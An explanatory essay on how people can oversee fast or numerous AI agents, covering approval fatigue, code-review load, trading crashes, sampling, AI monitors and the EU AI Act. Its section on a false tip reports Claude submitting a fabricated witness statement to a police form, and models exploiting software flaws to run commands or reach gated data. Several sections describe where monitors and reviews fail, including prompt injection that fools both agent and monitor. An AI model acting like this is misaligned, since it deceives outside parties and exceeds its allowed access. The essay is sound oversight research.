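*Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) reports a test of 42 US Navy personnel who redirected missiles in a flight simulation. The missiles flew themselves, so the operators only had to make new plans. Operators with 16 missiles performed clearly worse than those with 8 or 12, and had a poorer grasp of what was happening. The results also suggested that performance drops when a person is busy more than about 70% of the time. At that limit, the supervisor in the example would handle 84 requests an hour instead of 120.

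These limits probably don't carry over exactly to language agents. Missiles on a screen all do the same kind of thing, while one agent may be editing a tax form and the next debugging a payment system. Switching between agents should therefore take more effort, so a limit of a dozen may be too high for anyone who has to understand the work. But agents, unlike missiles, can wait, which makes a slow supervisor less dangerous.

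Supervisors also miss things when there is rarely anything to find. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that many of these misses came from pressing the usual "no tool" key too quickly, and found that people caught most of them if they could correct their last answer. Later experiments with harder images found less benefit, but the result still suggests giving people half a minute to withdraw their approval of an agent's email.

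### How people supervise coding agents

Claude Code asks its user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupt more, stopping Claude in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic interprets the difference as a shift from approving each step in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures fit that interpretation, but they don't show how many problems users missed.

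Users mostly interrupt Claude for reasons other than an emergency. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the user thought Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A faster agent would be interrupted less often for being slow, but it would also leave users less time to supply information or corrections.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. At 50 tokens per second an agent can write up to 2,250 tokens in that time, which would take seven minutes to read, so users who reply promptly can't have read it all. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

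Agents get less human supervision on harder tasks. In a sample of about a million tool calls by agents built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Overall, 73% of calls appeared to have a person in the loop, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Claude classified each call without seeing what came before or after it, so Anthropic's customers may have had checks that Anthropic couldn't see. "In the loop" can also mean little more than that a person set the task.

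Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. This doesn't show that they approve carelessly, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. A better measure is the share of harmful requests that people approve, and the luggage experiments suggest that people miss a larger share when harmful requests are rare.

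Willison considers confirmation fatigue a real problem, and prefers Claude Code's auto mode to asking a person to click "OK" every few steps. In auto mode, an AI model decides whether to allow an action. This isn't complete protection either, since by the figures Willison discusses, it would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases.

### Code review after output doubled

Many companies don't watch their coding agents work, and rely on a developer's colleagues to review the finished code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to those reviews at a software company whose technology chief told engineers to double their output with AI. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. By the end, AI wrote about 90% of them.

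Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, partly because each developer's output roughly doubled. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each had twice as many pull requests to review. The table shows how the company coped.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
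| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold (both figures come from multiplying the shares by the volume). The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

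It looks as if people can carefully review only a fixed amount of work, and the rest is approved quickly or left to software. Serial speed hardly matters here, because a pull request adds to the queue whether an agent took five minutes or an hour to write it.

The missing reviews did no visible harm. The share of pull requests that later undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. Perhaps much of the old reviewing wasn't catching serious faults, in which case the company lost less than the table suggests. The company was also an unusually favourable setting, with no limit on spending for AI tools.

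Human review drops most where one person runs many agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code repositories for AI research. Somebody other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and that rate barely changed between early 2024 and mid-2026. For people running fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. Only part of that gap is due to the agents, because the same group's rate was already about 50% before such tools were in use. The difference between AI-written and other changes disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors equally, so a few very productive people account for much of it.

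AI reviewers don't seem to have relieved the pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) compared how much developers used AI for reviewing with how much trouble they had with the volume of reviews, and the results didn't support the idea that AI review makes the trouble go away. Some interviews suggested that overloaded teams may be more likely to turn to AI reviewers, so the comparison can't rule out that the tools help.

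### Two failures in automated trading

Financial markets have more experience than most industries with software that acts faster than people can respond. On 6 May 2010, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. According to the joint report of the two US market regulators, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Other firms' computers then began passing contracts rapidly back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

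The price fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic rule at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then recovered. Five seconds is too short for a person to understand a crash, but it was long enough for buy orders to arrive. A pause can therefore help even if nobody makes a decision during it.

Stopping the whole futures market worked better than having each firm stop separately. The separate pauses made the day worse for individual shares and funds. Many firms had set their trading systems to stop when prices moved sharply, so that staff could assess the risks. With so many buyers and sellers gone at once, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values, some at a cent and some at $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by three o'clock, and the exchanges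 later cancelled those trades.

Knight Capital's failure two years later shows how expensive a slow human response can be. On 1 August 2012, the firm was meant to start using new trading software on eight servers, but a technician had missed one. An old, unused function on that server started running and kept sending orders after they had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks and lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

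Knight's staff had information that could have helped. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, an internal system had sent 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but they weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Senior staff did see a large position building up in one account, but the program that displayed it relied on people to notice problems and didn't show the account's limit. While trying to fix the fault, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began to misbehave as well.

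The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing enforced it automatically. By the end Knight held about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting purchases and short sales together. If these built up at a steady rate, they passed the limit in less than a second. An automatic limit would have made the loss small instead of disastrous, and the staff could not plausibly have reacted fast enough to do the same.

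Knight's system made about 1,500 trades a second, roughly a thousand times the fast agent's rate of actions with instant tools, but a minute without oversight is too long for either. Trades are far easier to limit than an agent's actions, because every order has a size in dollars that software can add up. No single number captures the risk of an agent that edits files, fills in forms and sends messages.

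### A false tip that went unnoticed for ten weeks

Some failures have little to do with speed. In July 2026, Anthropic ran a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carried them out. One page was about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. Claude submitted the form, writing that it remembered seeing someone nearby who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

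Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), which quotes the company's account, reports that Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Claude submitted the tip at about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July and that Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September.

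Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached an investigator. They called the delay unacceptable.

The false statement was about 30 words long, which a model writes in under a second at 50 tokens per second. At an audiobook narrator's pace, it would have taken about 12 seconds. Nobody was watching, so the extra 11 seconds would have changed nothing. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip, which would have sat in the same unread logs even if the model had run a hundred times slower.

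Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes models that ran commands on a server through a software flaw, or reached data that was supposed to require a fee or an access token. The company judges that the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects. It has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

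The volume of logs helps to explain the delay. Earlier in the year, Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests that a partner had mistakenly connected to the internet. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic discovered in August.

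It then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A person spending five minutes on each of those would need more than 380 working years. At that scale, people can only choose what the software looks for and examine what it finds.

### Approval before irreversible actions

A person could have stopped the false tip if the test had required approval before any form went to a real organisation. Approval works however fast the agent runs, because the agent waits for it. The time this takes depends on how many actions need approval. The next table uses the two-second tools from the earlier example and Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of actions are irreversible.

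| | One agent at 300 tokens/s | Six agents at 50 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per hour | 1,350 | 3,600 |
| Time to approve all of them, at 10 s each | 3.8 hours | 10 hours |
| Irreversible actions per hour | 11 | 29 |
| Time to approve only those, at 30 s each | 5 minutes | 14 minutes |

One person cannot approve every action in either case, and anyone who tries will soon be approving actions without reading them. If only irreversible actions need approval, one person can handle six agents and still have time to think about each action. With 100 slow agents, each hour of operation would require four hours of approvals, so a large fleet needs either several supervisors or work that seldom requires approval.

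Waiting for approval delays a fast agent proportionally more than a slow one. If the supervisor takes ten minutes to answer each request, an hour of the fast agent's work takes nearly three hours, and the operator has paid six times the price per token for an agent that is mostly idle. Each slow agent makes about five requests an hour, so an hour of its work takes less than two. Frequent approvals therefore remove much of the commercial reason to buy speed.

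Operators can avoid this by separating the fast part of a job from the risky part. OpenAI's engineers use Ultrafast during outages to read logs and prepare fixes, but they remain responsible for judgment and for deploying the fixes. Reading a log changes nothing, so the agent can do it without approval, as fast as the hardware allows.

The weakness is that someone must decide in advance which actions are irreversible. Submitting a web form looks harmless in most settings, and Anthropic's list of banned actions left it out. A safer rule would require approval for anything that leaves the operator's own systems, unless it is on a list of exceptions. People would then get more requests and approve more of them carelessly, so the list of exceptions would need regular review.

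### Speed limits

To stop an agent within k steps of a mistake, a supervisor who needs T seconds to react must have an agent that takes at least T/k seconds per step. If a step takes n tokens and u seconds of tool time, the highest safe serial speed is:

s = n / (T/k − u)

If oversight has a one-minute delay, each step takes 200 tokens and each tool call takes two seconds, an agent limited to 20 steps during the delay can generate at most 200 tokens per second. A limit of 10 steps lowers the maximum to 50 tokens per second, and a limit of 5 lowers it to 20. The ordinary speed of 2026 is therefore slow enough when ten wrong steps are tolerable, but much too fast when the second wrong step could be fatal.

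Limiting tokens is a clumsy way to achieve this, because most tokens are reasoning and have no effect until the agent acts. An operator could instead let the agent write at 300 tokens per second and delay each action by 3.3 seconds. The agent would then take one step every six seconds, the same rate as a slow agent, and the supervisor could read a short command of up to about 17 tokens during the delay. Steps that only read data could skip it. The delay would also still work on a faster chip, whereas the operator would have to recalculate a token limit whenever a model began to use fewer tokens for the same content.

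Limiting the speed of agents does not reduce the amount of work to review, because an operator who wants the same output will run more copies, which is usually cheaper anyway. If those copies share one supervisor, it takes longer for anybody to notice a mistake.

### Automatic pauses

Operators can set software to pause an agent automatically when it exceeds a spending limit, deletes more than a set number of files, fails at the same thing several times or contacts an unfamiliar website. This is close to essential for fast agents, because a rule can stop the fast agent before its next step, while a person takes a minute to react and the agent takes 22 more steps in that time.

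With many slow agents, the operator has to apply limits to the whole group. If each of 100 agents may send 50 emails an hour, together they can send 5,000 an hour without any agent exceeding its limit. Knight's software had the same problem on a larger scale, since each order was small but the orders together caused the harm.

Too many pauses at once create a queue. If each of the 100 agents pauses once an hour and each pause takes two minutes of a person's time, the operator needs more than three full-time supervisors just to restart them. Simultaneous pauses also caused problems in US stock markets on 24 August 2015, when rules introduced after the 2010 crash halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. The halts made it harder to work out what the funds were worth, because many of the shares they held weren't trading either.

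Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do damage. If an agent is stopped after moving half of a customer database to a new system, both halves may be unusable. The operator needs to plan where an agent can stop safely, which is more work than adding a stop button.

### Sampling

A person who spends one hour reading for every hour of output can cover a fifty-seventh of it, or 1.75%, in the example without tool time. If a single bad action is hidden in that hour, the chance of finding it is 1.75%. If the agents repeat the same bad action k times and the reader chooses passages at random, the chance of seeing it at least once is:

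1 − (1 − 0.0175)^k

For 100 repetitions that comes to 83%. Random sampling is therefore good at finding repeated behaviour but nearly useless for finding single events, at any serial speed. It would probably have missed the false tip, but it might well have revealed that the model was submitting forms to real organisations, if the model did so often.

Reviewers are more likely to catch a harmful action if they check the riskiest actions first. If software can pick out every action that reaches an outside organisation, and these make up 1% of the total, a person has time to read all of them. Checking a random sample of the rest is still worthwhile because it shows what the software leaves out.

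### AI monitors

Only another model can read everything an agent writes in real time. Because models read much faster than they write, a monitor can keep up even with an agent writing 300 tokens per second. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the tool call from running, ends the task and alerts a person. It probably wouldn't have stopped the false tip, because internet use was an intended part of that test.

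Checking each action before it runs slows a fast agent proportionally more than a slow one. If a check takes half a second, the fast agent's step becomes 19% longer and the slow agent's 8%. An operator could make the agent wait only for actions that aren't easy to undo, and run the other checks while the agent acts.

False alarms bring the volume problem back. Suppose a monitor catches 89% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, six slow agents produce a genuine alarm about every three hours and 36 false ones every hour. A person who checks every alarm spends 18 minutes an hour doing so and finds a harmful action about once in 110 alarms. People miss a lot under these conditions. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would help the person stay attentive more than catching slightly more of the harmful actions would.

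Monitors can also fail in ways that people wouldn't. Willison worries most about prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for an agent in a web page or document that it reads. The monitor may read the same hidden text, and if it and the agent are copies of one model, they may make the same mistake. A person should therefore still check some of the actions that the monitor allowed.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

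The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used to sort or select job applicants, judge creditworthiness, run critical infrastructure or assist the police. An agent that writes ordinary software is usually not classed as high-risk.

Under Article 14, providers must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The people responsible must be able to:

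- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of the tendency to trust a machine too readily
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Another article obliges organisations that use these systems to give the task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

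Article 14 doesn't limit how fast an agent can run or how many agents one person can supervise. It also doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this two-person check for the police and border authorities.

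The word "effectively" is open to interpretation for fast agents. If an agent takes 22 steps before anyone can press the stop button, the button satisfies the text only nominally. A provider could argue that automatic pauses and delayed actions give people a real chance to intervene, and the requirement that oversight suit the system's autonomy supports that reading. An AI monitor that no person supervises would be hard to defend, because the article is about what people can do.

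The harder problem with many slow agents is that a supervisor with hundreds of cases an hour may be unable to override anything in practice. An employer whose agents reject 2,000 applicants overnight could hold the rejection letters until someone has looked at a sample and at the doubtful cases. If the supervisor clicks through all 2,000 in the morning, the employer will struggle to argue that the supervisor was alert to automation bias.

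These rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. According to the law firm VdA, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is built into products or serves as their safety component. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that the amendments keep the Act's risk-based approach and mainly change the deadlines.
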